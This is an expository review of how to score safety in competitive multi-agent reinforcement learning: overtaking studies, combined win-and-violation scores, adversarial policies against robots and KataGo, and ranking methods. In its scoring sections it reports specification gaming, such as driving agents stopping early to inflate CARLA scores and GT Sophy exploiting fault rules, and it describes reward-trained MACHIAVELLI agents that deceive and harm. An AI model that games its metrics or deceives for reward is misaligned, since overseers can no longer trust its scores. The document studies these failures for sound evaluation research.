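In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained a car in simulation against four opponents running Follow the Gap, a hand-written method that steers towards the widest opening and won the competition in 2018. The learning car received only its own speed, its steering angle and ten distance measurements, so it had to infer where the others were. It earned reward for progress along the track, but earned less when it drove near an obstacle or steered abruptly. Any collision deducted 25 points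 and ended the attempt.

At first the researchers also rewarded overtaking. The car then drove badly whenever no opponent was directly in front of it, so they removed that reward.

They compared this car with one trained alone. Each tried to pass a single slower car that ran Follow the Gap or one of the two learned policies:

| | Simulation | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of the overtaking car | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
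| Top speed of the car in front | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Successful passes, trained with opponents | 88% | 87% |
| Successful passes, trained alone | 55% | 56% |
| What counts as a failure | Crash or time limit | Crash or no pass within a lap |

In simulation, every attempt ended in either a pass or a crash, so the crash rates were 12% for the car trained with opponents and 45% for the car trained alone. This is direct evidence that training with opponents made overtaking safer. Crash rates can't be calculated from the real-world success rates of 87% and 56%, because a car could also fail by staying behind for the whole lap. Steiner and colleagues recorded these harmless failures separately, but the headline success rates count them as failures along with crashes.

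The almost identical success rates suggest that the learned behaviour transferred well to real cars, as Steiner and colleagues conclude. But the real test was easier in one respect, because the researchers had slowed the opponent to create more chances to overtake. The overtaking car could drive twice as fast as its opponent, compared with only a third faster in simulation.

The opponents also didn't learn during the test. On the real track, all methods did better against the learned policies than against Follow the Gap, and Steiner and colleagues observed that the learned policies helped avoid collisions while being overtaken. Part of the measured safety therefore came from how the opponents drove. An opponent could have made the pass fail by swerving into the overtaking car, since a crash counted as a failed attempt regardless of which car caused it.

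Earlier work on overtaking reports even less. Steiner and colleagues cite a study in which real F1TENTH cars completed 39.5% of their overtaking attempts, but the study did not separate crashes from attempts that the car broke off safely. Another team won several F1TENTH competitions with its overtaking method but did not publish the method's success rate. A win shows that a car was fast enough and finished the race, but not how many dangerous situations it caused.

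Some races assign fault. The Indy Autonomous Challenge simulation race used a right-of-way rule, which is simple to apply. The stewards at the Gran Turismo events could consider more circumstances, but their judgements are harder to reproduce. Both systems mainly cover contact between cars, so they can miss incidents like the spin that made Hartmann and colleagues' controller lose third place.

### A contest that records both

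The touchdown game of Wu and colleagues comes closest here to being a benchmark for safe competition. Both robots learn, a fixed rule assigns fault, and the results include a safe rate and a win rate. However, Wu and colleagues designed the game to test their own method, and it covers only two-sided contests. Because a match ends at the first violation, the results show whether a robot committed one, but not whether the robot would have committed more or how much damage it would have done.

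The table compares the main environments. Only the touchdown game combines learning opponents with a published safe rate.

| Environment | Who competes | Do opponents learn? | Violations recorded | Is fault assigned? | What researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Robosuite | Nobody | No opponents | Steps too close to an obstacle, falls | No | Reward and cost |
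| Safety-Gymnasium, multi-agent tasks | Nobody | No opponents | Excess speed, finger joints out of range | No | Reward and cost |
| SafeDiSTL tasks | Nobody | No opponents | Worst violation in each episode | Cost divided by influence | Safe completion, traffic flow |
| PettingZoo | Depends on the game | They can | None required | No | Reward |
| OpenSpiel | Depends on the game | They can | None required | No | Payoff, exploitability |
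| Google Research Football | Two teams | They can | Fouls and cards | Yes, by a simulated referee | Mainly goals |
| F1TENTH overtaking study | Two model cars | Not during the test | Crashes | No | Successful passes, time taken |
| Indy simulation race | Several simulated cars | Depends on the teams | Collisions | Yes, by right of way | Finishing order |
| Touchdown game | Two legged robots | Yes, in training | Falls, leaving the field, collisions | Yes, by relative motion | Win rate and safe rate |

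## How should a score combine winning and safety?

The touchdown game produces a win rate and a safe rate, but organisers who want to name a winner need a single ranking. Suppose three agents, Reckless, Balanced and Cautious, each play 100 matches against the same opponents. For now, only violations that were the agent's own fault count, and no agent commits more than one per match. Reckless wins 62 matches and commits 25 violations, 14 of them in matches it won. Balanced wins 54 and commits 5, 2 of them in matches it won. Cautious wins 40 and commits 1, in a match it did not win.

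| Rule | Reckless | Balanced | Cautious | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 62 | 54 | 40 | Reckless |
| Wins minus 1 per violation | 37 | 49 | 39 | Balanced |
| Wins × safe rate | 46.5 | 51.3 | 39.6 | Balanced |
| Wins without a violation | 48 | 52 | 40 | Balanced |
| Wins, with at most 2 violations allowed | Out | Out | 40 | Cautious |
| Fewest violations first | Third | Second | First | Cautious |

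The agents play the same way in every row, but each ranks first in at least one. Counting only wins favours reckless agents. For example, the single-agent drones of Geles and colleagues won the most mixed races but usually crashed. The other rules all discourage violations, but developers can exploit each one in a different way.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest combined score is

score = wins − λ × violations

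where λ is the number of wins that one violation costs. Reckless leads while λ is below 0.4, Balanced leads between 0.4 and 3.5, and Cautious leads above 3.5. At λ = 3.5, the organisers are willing to give up three and a half wins to prevent one violation.

A fixed penalty doesn't deter a foul that improves the agent's chance of winning by enough. If λ is 0.4, a foul that raises that chance by 50 percentage points is still worth committing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) warns that a fixed penalty for collisions can leave an agent better off driving recklessly, and recommends adjusting the penalty during training to meet a chosen collision rate, as Lagrangian methods do. This helps a developer train one agent, but it doesn't set a single λ for a benchmark, because different agents would need different penalties to stay within the same limit.

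### Multiplying success by a safety factor

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard where teams compete for the highest score, though their cars drive through simulated traffic rather than race each other. The score for a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a safety factor that starts at 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every violation multiplies P by a fixed number: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route after hitting two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6² = 36.

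Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this rule can reward a car for stopping early. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and I the factor by which an average kilometre reduces P. After a fraction x of the route, the expected score is approximately

100 · x · I^(xL)

The first part grows in proportion to distance, but the second shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks at x = −1/(L ln I). For their car, with L = 10.3 and I = 0.43, the peak is at 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 kilometres. On routes of this length, finishing gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907.

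Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this by making the car stop after 1.5 kilometres. On the official validation routes, its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although it drove no better and completed only 11% of the route instead of 69%. On the leaderboard's test routes, none of the strong entries they list completed more than about 18%, and they infer that all of them stopped early, either deliberately or in effect. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* included a penalty for driving too slowly, but it applied only each time a car completed a quarter of the route, so a car that stopped after 11% avoided it.

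CARLA acknowledged the problem and changed the rule in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the safety factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of violations of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.40 for a red light. If a car commits violations at a steady rate, with a total weight of k over the full route, its score after a fraction x is about 100x/(1 + kx). This always increases with x, so driving on pays.

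A car can still score higher by stopping just before a dangerous stretch. If it has driven 90% of the route without a violation, it has 90 points. If it then finishes but hits a vehicle on the way, it gets 59. Stopping therefore gives a higher expected score if the chance of that collision is above about 24%. Stopping may even be safer, but the score again depends partly on choosing when to stop.

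The new formula also penalizes repeated collisions less. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 41 points, the second by 17 and the third by 9. A car that finishes after ten such collisions scores 12.5, compared with 0.6 under the old rule.

Organisers who multiply a winning score by a safety score also have to decide whether to do so for each match or once over all matches. The table multiplies each agent's total wins by its overall safe rate, which puts Balanced first. If each win instead earned 1 point, or 0.6 when the winner committed a violation, Reckless would get 48 + 14 × 0.6 = 56.4 points and Balanced would get 53.2. Reckless benefits from scoring each match separately because 11 of its 25 violations came in matches it did not win, where its score was already zero and the penalty had no effect.

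### Counting only safe wins

A stricter rule gives no credit for a win that includes a violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a similar measure for single agents, counting how often an agent reaches its goal during training and how often it does so without breaking any constraint.

The number of successes and the number of safe successes can differ widely. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published agents that follow spoken-style instructions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table", through simulated buildings. The standard success rate measures only whether the agent stops within three metres of its goal. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful attempts included contact with a wall or furniture. Pham and colleagues then added a guard that blocks risky forward steps. In the usual simulator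 setting, it left the success rate unchanged but raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

In a contest, the safe-win count, like the match-by-match product, ignores violations in lost matches. Balanced could commit ten more violations in matches it was going to lose and still have 52 safe wins. The score therefore gives an agent that is behind no reason to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre.

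Wu and colleagues use a related rule in the touchdown game, where a violation ends the match and the other robot wins. If play stayed the same, our three agents would still score 48, 52 and 40. The rule gives every match an ordinary result, so organisers can use standard tools such as Elo ratings, which estimate each player's strength from its results against the others.

Making a violation an immediate loss also rewards an opponent for provoking one, which a safe-win count need not do. Penalising a violation more than an ordinary defeat might deter violations, but in a zero-sum game it also increases the reward for provoking them, because the opponent gains whatever the violator loses.

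### Setting a limit or ranking by safety first

With a limit of 2%, only Cautious qualifies. At 5%, Balanced also qualifies and beats Cautious. Reducing violations further below the limit doesn't improve an agent's score, so if violations help it win, it gains by committing as many as the limit allows. The evaluation of new Gran Turismo agents against GT Sophy used limits of this kind for contact and time off the course.

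A limit is also hard to enforce with a short test. If the limit is 2% and the test is 100 matches, an agent passes with two violations or fewer. An agent that violates safety in 3% of its matches has a 42% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 1% has an 8% chance of failing. If a team may enter many slightly different versions of an unsafe agent, one will probably pass by luck.

Ranking by safety first avoids choosing a limit, but it lets the smallest difference in violations outweigh any difference in wins. An agent with no violations and no wins would rank above Cautious. The passive robot defender from the touchdown trials would rank very high under this rule.

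A minimum performance standard can prevent this. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares safe learning methods on "safe reward" among those with a safety probability of at least 50%, and on safety probability among those with positive safe reward. A contest could similarly require a minimum number of wins before it ranks agents by safety.

### What Safety Gym and MACHIAVELLI reported

Safety Gym, released by OpenAI in 2019, was an early attempt to standardise how researchers measure safe learning. In its tasks, a single robot moves through clutter to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended reporting three numbers in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: the final agent's average reward per attempt, its average cost per attempt, and the average cost per step over all of training.

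They ranked agents without merging these numbers. Any agent that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it. Among those that meet it, one agent ranks above another only if it is better on reward or training cost and at least as good on the other. This can leave two agents unranked relative to each other.

The next table shows some of their results, averaged over 18 tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the cost. PPO has the value 1 in every column.

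| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Ray and colleagues concluded that CPO performs poorly compared with Lagrangian methods because they put meeting the cost limit ahead of reward. If we instead subtract λ times the excess cost from the reward, the best algorithm depends on λ, as in the invented example. TRPO scores highest when λ is below about 0.58, CPO from there to about 0.79, and Lagrangian TRPO above that.

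Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, still reports reward and cost separately. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tests safe learning on industrial planning problems, considers them together. It first finds the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those that no other algorithm beats on both reward and violations. It then combines reward and violations with a range of weights to show which algorithm leads at each. The paper warns that putting both on a common scale can shrink large differences in violations, which favours high-reward methods.

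MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) measures harm in 134 text-based games. At each step, the agent chooses from a list of actions, and annotations record whether an action involves deception, killing, theft or other harm. The benchmark reports the agent's game points as a percentage of the maximum and reports harms separately, on a scale where a random agent scores 100. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained only for reward were the best at reaching their goals but also behaved unethically most often.

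Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. The reward-trained agent earned 29.7% of the points and scored 162 for violations. A version trained with an "artificial conscience", which penalises actions that a classifier considers harmful, earned 27.7% and scored 106. This removed most of the excess violations over the random agent, with a loss of only two percentage points. The random agent still causes avoidable harm, however, since an agent that picked the least harmful actions from the annotations scored 82.

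Mujtaba and colleagues extended the benchmark by plotting points against violations for different settings of their own method, which combines the trained agent's choices with a classifier's during play. Readers can see from the plot how many points the agent loses for each reduction in harm and decide for themselves how many points a reduction is worth.

### Which violations should count?

A count of violations weights them all equally. In the MACHIAVELLI games, for example, the total doesn't change if an agent deceives someone instead of killing them. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and deception were negatively correlated, probably because the stories often offer deception as the milder alternative.

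Weighting violations by severity helps, but the weights are value judgements too. Under both versions of CARLA's rule, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route gets 50 points, the same as a car that drives half the route without a violation and then stops. Few people would consider these two results equally good. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that another common driving measure, the share of scenarios solved correctly, ignores severity.

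*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports how often an agent exceeds its cost limit and the average severity of these violations. The average can mislead on its own. Suppose an agent has nine violations of severity 1 and one of severity 10, for an average of 1.9. If training removes the nine mild ones, the average rises to 10 although the agent has become safer.

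*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) compares only agents with similar rewards, so it does not have to decide how much reward offsets a given severity. Contest organisers could similarly compare the violations of agents that win equally often, if enough such agents exist.

Fault attribution can also change the ranking. Suppose opponents run into Balanced in ten more matches, and the organisers count every collision regardless of fault. Balanced then has 15 violations and leads only when λ is between 0.8 and 1, instead of between 0.4 and 3.5. A rival could cause such collisions deliberately. If the organisers count only violations at fault, agents may exploit gaps in the fault rule, as GT Sophy did. Reporting both totals would at least show how much the ranking depends on the fault rule.

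The definition of a collision also affects the score. The simulator Pham and colleagues used normally lets an agent slide along a wall after touching it. When they made the wall stop the agent instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Some software detects collisions only by checking whether the agent failed to move, so it misses contact when the agent slides.

Violations during training should be reported separately, because they matter more on a practice track, where a crash can injure people, than in a simulator. Ray and colleagues chose to measure the average cost per step across all of training, because a lower value means fewer unsafe things happened. They acknowledge that this measure cannot distinguish a stable run from one that oscillates around the same average.

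Newer measures can distinguish these runs. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often an agent exceeds its limit in the last 70% of training and how long it takes to recover. *CRAX* (2026) adds up only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues had argued against ignoring costs below the limit, because they also represent unsafe events.

### How many matches does a safety claim need?

An agent that commits no violation in a test may still commit one later. If the true rate is p and the matches are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n matches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

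p ≈ 3/n

which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures violation rates over 100 episodes by default. A perfect result in such a test shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 matches without a violation. If there is a single violation, it takes about 47,000.

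Simulating 30,000 matches may take only a few hours, but 30,000 real drone races of 16 seconds would take 133 hours of flying, not counting breaks. The matches must also differ. If two agents always choose the same action in the same situation and start from the same positions, a perfectly repeatable simulator will produce the same match every time, and 30,000 copies are no more informative than one.

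Our three agents have played too few matches to show which is safest. Cautious had one violation in 100 matches, so its true violation rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. The range for Balanced is 1.6% to 11.3%. The ranges overlap, so a ranking that puts Cautious first on safety may partly reflect luck.

Rare but severe violations are even harder to handle. As Wu and colleagues note, a limit on average cost can permit occasional catastrophes. If the limit is 1 per match, an agent could meet it while having an accident with a cost of 1,000 once every 1,000 matches on average. In a test of 300 matches, there is a 74% chance that no accident would occur and the measured average cost would be zero.

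Like any crash rate, these figures apply only to the opponents in the test.

### One number or two?

A single score ranks every agent and gives developers a clear target. If a benchmark reports wins and violations separately, a developer can advertise whichever number looks better, and there may be no overall winner. None of our three agents, for example, beats another on both. Separate numbers would rule out an agent only if another beat it on both, as Balanced would beat an agent with 50 wins and 6 violations.

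The case for two numbers is that a single score requires an exchange rate, λ, between wins and harm. The right λ depends on whether a violation means a scratched model car or an injured person, and on who bears the harm. No experiment can show whether it should be 0.4 or 3.5. If a benchmark's designers choose λ, they make this decision for everyone who uses the ranking. Choosing a limit involves a similar judgement, since moving it from 2% to 5% changes the winner from Cautious to Balanced. But a limit is easier to discuss in public, because people can more readily say how many injuries they would accept than how many wins an injury is worth.

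For research, the better choice is to publish wins, safe wins and violations separately, along with the range of λ over which each agent leads. Readers can then see that Balanced comes first at any penalty between 0.4 and 3.5 wins per violation, and decide whether their own penalty is in that range. A contest that must name a winner can set a limit on violations before the matches begin and rank the agents that meet it by safe wins. Because the limit counts violations in lost matches too, an agent that is behind still has a reason to play safely.

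## Against which opponents should an agent be tested?

An agent's score depends on which opponents it faces, whichever scoring rule the organisers choose. Suppose an agent commits an at-fault violation in 1% of its matches against each of nine opponents and in 40% against a tenth. Its average is 4.9%, so it fails a limit of 3%. If the organisers add ten more opponents like the first nine, the average falls to 2.95% and the agent passes, even though it still commits violations in 40% of its matches against the tenth opponent.

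Several research groups have deliberately looked for opponents like the tenth, and they have found them even for agents with excellent average results.

### Opponents trained to beat one agent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze one robot's policy, the victim, and trained an opponent to beat it. A frozen victim is part of the environment, so the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The opponent had black-box access, meaning it could observe the victim's actions in any number of matches but could not see the victim's network weights. Training the opponent took less than 3% as many steps as training the victim, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

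Gleave and colleagues studied a game in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of matches, while a blocker trained to attack the runner won 86%. The trained blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of matches, so seeing the blocker had caused the falls. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches.

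This matters for safety because a fall can count as a violation, as in the touchdown game. An opponent of this kind could win that game by making the other robot violate safety, and it would never be at fault under a rule based on contact.

The attack did not always work. In sumo, where a fallen robot loses immediately, the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of matches while trying to tackle the kneeling robot, but against two other victims the attacker did worse than normal opponents did. The attack also did poorly when both robots had four-legged bodies, perhaps because the attacker then had fewer joints it could use to confuse the victim.

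Those robots were not especially good players, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They had gray-box access, which let them run KataGo's network on any position without seeing its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and it is already superhuman with 4,096 search steps, called visits. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

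The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until one move before the capture. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. Years of ordinary play can therefore miss weaknesses that a deliberate search would find.

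### Do the defences hold?

Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the attacker, which reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the improved runner. The new attacker won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences in Go. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding hand-written ring positions to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender improved in turn. For the third, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

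| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different attackers produced these results, so the rows do not show how more search affects any one attacker. More search did help in some cases. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536, and the one that won 81% at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096.

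The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. After the nine rounds, for example, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already faced. But training the attacker with the 81% win rate took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. A good result against known attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do against a new one.

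### Why rankings depend on the pool

Organisers usually combine results against many opponents into a ranking. Rock-paper-scissors shows how much that ranking can depend on which agents enter. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and three agents always play rock, paper and scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average 0. Adding a second copy of rock puts paper in the lead, although none of the original agents has changed how it plays. Paper beats both rocks and loses to scissors, so it averages (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +1/3. Scissors loses to both rocks and beats paper, so it averages −1/3.

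Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same problem. It gives each agent a rating θ and predicts that agent i beats agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400))

Elo assumes that a single number captures an agent's strength against every opponent. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) notes that a rock player can gain a high Elo rating just because more scissors players join the tournament. Suppose two rock players, one paper player and one scissors player each play one another once, with a draw counted as half a win. Fitting Elo to the results puts paper about 92 points above the rock players and scissors about 92 below them. Elo then predicts that paper beats scissors 74% of the time, although scissors wins every time.

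*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging, which corrects for copies of agents in the pool. It uses a game in which two players each choose an agent from the pool, and the payoff is the result between those agents. An agent's score is its average payoff against the equilibrium of this game that spreads its choices most evenly. In a pool of paper, scissors and two copies of rock, that equilibrium picks paper and scissors a third of the time each and each copy of rock a sixth of the time, and all four agents score 0.

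But Nash averaging assumes a two-player zero-sum game. With more players or partly shared interests, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains, equilibria are hard to compute and there may be several to choose from. α-Rank works in these games too. It imagines a population in which everyone uses the same agent until one member tries another. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the probability that the newcomer takes over as

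ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

Here Δ is the newcomer's advantage in payoff, m is the population size and α sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. With m = 50 and αΔ = 0.1, the newcomer takes over about 9.6% of the time, compared with about 0.07% if it has an equally large disadvantage. An agent's score is the share of time the population uses it in the long run.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, *α-Rank* (2019) gives each agent a score of 0.33. *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes the ability to handle such cycles as a main advantage over Elo. But α-Rank does not correct for duplicate agents. If a second rock is added and α is very large, paper scores 0.4 and the other three agents score 0.2 each.

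| Method | Main assumption | Scores after the second rock enters |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | The pool represents the opponents that matter | Paper +1/3, rocks 0, scissors −1/3 |
| Elo | One number describes an agent's strength | Paper +92, rocks 0, scissors −92 |
| Nash averaging | Two-player zero-sum game | All 0 |
| α-Rank | Better agents spread through a population | Paper 0.4, all others 0.2 |

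Social-choice methods treat evaluation as an election, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls Voting-as-Evaluation. Each task is a voter, and its vote is a ranking of the agents from best to worst. For example, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes an election among game-playing agents with 57 Atari games as the voters. The method uses only the rankings, so organisers do not have to put scores from different games on a common scale. In a contest, each opponent could be a voter.

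For safety, however, the size of a difference matters. Suppose agent A violates safety in 1%, 1% and 40% of its matches against three opponents, and agent B in 2% against each. A is safer against two of the three opponents, so it wins a majority vote. Nash averaging can also hide a high violation rate against one opponent. If a reckless opponent causes many crashes but loses every match, it gets zero weight in the equilibrium, so the violations it provokes do not count.

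### The worst-case violation rate

A safety score needs a counterpart to exploitability, which measures a policy against its worst opponent instead of the average one. Let F(π, μ) be the probability that agent π commits at least one at-fault violation in a match against opponent μ. For a stated class of opponents M, the worst-case violation rate is

W(π) = max over μ in M of F(π, μ)

The agent in the opening example has a W of 40% over its ten opponents, and W stays at 40% however many gentle opponents the organisers add. Adding an opponent can raise W but cannot lower it.

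A claim has to specify the class of opponents, M, that it covers. M could include every opponent that obeys the rules of the race, or every opponent that an attacker could train with black-box access and a fixed amount of computation. If the class is too wide, the measure may no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this problem in a game where the players' interests were not opposed. An attacker trained only to lower the victim's reward collected no coins, which reduced every victim's reward to zero. Similarly, a driver determined to crash might hit even the most careful car.

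To fix this, the paper restricts the attacker to rational play, meaning play that would make sense with some possible partner. In another test, a policy that earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself earned only 4.6 with such an attacker. The policy relied on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise. An ordinary new partner could expose this weakness by accident, so it is more informative than a failure caused by an attacker that refuses to play.

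To estimate W, a tester freezes the agent and trains an opponent that earns 1 for each match in which the agent commits an at-fault violation and 0 otherwise. Violations may be so rare at first that the opponent has nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with KataGo, so they first trained their attacker against older, weaker versions. A safety tester could start with an early version of the agent. Results can differ between training runs, so the tester should train several opponents, select the best and measure it in new matches.

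The result is a lower bound because the class may contain a more harmful opponent. If the selected attacker provokes violations in 120 of 1,000 new matches, W is probably at least 10%. If it provokes none, the agent may be safe or the attacker may have been poorly trained. In the nine-round experiment in Go, three of the intermediate defenders resisted their own attackers well, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers got stuck during training. An upper bound for a whole class would require a proof, like the one for perfect safety filters.

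An opponent trained to maximise its own reward can fail to reveal the tested agent's worst-case crash rate. Suppose the tested agent is a car that goes in 20% of meetings and yields in the rest, with Ganzfried's payoffs for the merging game. An opponent that always goes earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, while one that always yields earns 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. Training for reward therefore favours yielding, and the tester sees no crashes. An opponent trained to cause crashes always goes, which produces a crash rate of 20%.

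Testers should therefore train one attacker to win and another to provoke at-fault violations. The first shows what a selfish rival might do, and the second shows how much worse the outcome could be. The two aims are closer together if a violation loses the match, as in the touchdown game, but an attacker trained to win may still learn an easier way to do it. An attacker trained to provoke at-fault violations may exploit the fault rule, like the weaving car behind a defender that drives straight, so someone has to watch a sample of the matches to check whether the agent was really to blame.

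### A test protocol and its costs

No single kind of opponent covers all of these risks. A complete test could use six:

| Opponents | What they can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Past copies of the agent | Failures against familiar behaviour | Only the matches |
| Held-out opponents | Reliance on the habits of training partners | Designing, training and checking a pool |
| Reckless opponents | Reliance on others to avoid crashes | A few simple programs |
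| Trained attackers | Weaknesses specific to this agent | New training runs for every agent |
| Opponents that learn during the test | How quickly a rival finds a weakness | Long series of matches, repeated from the start |
| People | Tactics and misunderstandings that testers did not foresee | Time, pay and physical risk |

It makes sense to start with tests that don't require training an attacker, since these can already reveal failures such as an agent crashing into copies of itself. Passing them is weaker evidence than failing them, because an agent that beats simple opponents may still lose to a trained attacker. In Gleave and colleagues' study, opponents that moved randomly or stayed still won 30–50% of the penalty shoot-outs but almost never won in the other games, even those where the trained attacker won easily.

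Training attackers takes more computation than any other part of a simulated test because each agent needs its own attackers. At eight hours per attacker, training five for each of 20 contestants would take 800 hours, or 33 days, on a single four-core machine. Go requires far more computation, and the ring attack took over 2,200 days of it on one graphics card. A less demanding first step is to search for difficult starting situations without training an opponent, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does with a method called MADRID.

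Testers must also decide how much access to give the attacker. A rival may be unable to practise against the agent itself but able to practise against a similar one. The attacker trained on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, without practising against either. Even these low rates would be alarming for severe violations. I would give test attackers at least black-box access, because a rival can often study an agent's public matches or obtain a copy.

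In contests with more than two sides, a third party may cause an agent to fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a neutral agent to make others fail. It also warns that a team can fail much more often when one member acts at random. Testers therefore need to compare against a random agent before they attribute a failure to a clever attack.

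If opponents learn during the test, testers should report the violation rate after, say, 0, 100 and 1,000 matches of practice, and repeat the series with new learners. A single rate can miss attacks that succeed only after more practice. For example, after KataGo trained on ring positions, the original ring attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. After about 1,150 graphics-card days of further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. If the agent also learns during contests, testing a frozen copy is not enough, because the agent's behaviour may change afterwards. Gleave and colleagues note that, for this reason, developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after validating it.

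People are slow and expensive testers, but they can learn an attack from examples. One of the researchers in the KataGo study, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot over 90% of the time without a computer's help. Human testers should therefore see the trained attackers' best matches before they start testing. If the agent controls a real machine, the testers should try these tactics in simulation first.

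### Melting Pot's unfamiliar opponents

DeepMind's Melting Pot suite tests agents with held-out opponents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with more than 50 simulated worlds and more than 250 test scenarios. Some games are purely competitive or cooperative, but most mix the two, and they include several versions of Chicken. Developers may train their agents in each world as much as they like. In the test, these agents, called the focal population, meet a background population of agents they have never encountered. Focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The proportion matters because a greedy strategy may do little harm when one agent uses it and a lot when everyone does.

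The main score is the average reward of the focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the average reward of the background agents, since a drop could indicate that the focal agents harm others. This measure is too crude for a zero-sum contest, because every fair win also lowers the opponent's reward. A safety test would have to count violations against the background agents instead.

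*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a public contest held in 2023. The contest used four Melting Pot worlds, with 22 public scenarios for development and 51 held-out scenarios for the final. To build the background agents, designers chose a behaviour, such as cleaning a river only when others do, and trained agents to show it. They then checked each agent in 10–30 trial matches and rejected those that behaved differently. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier method.

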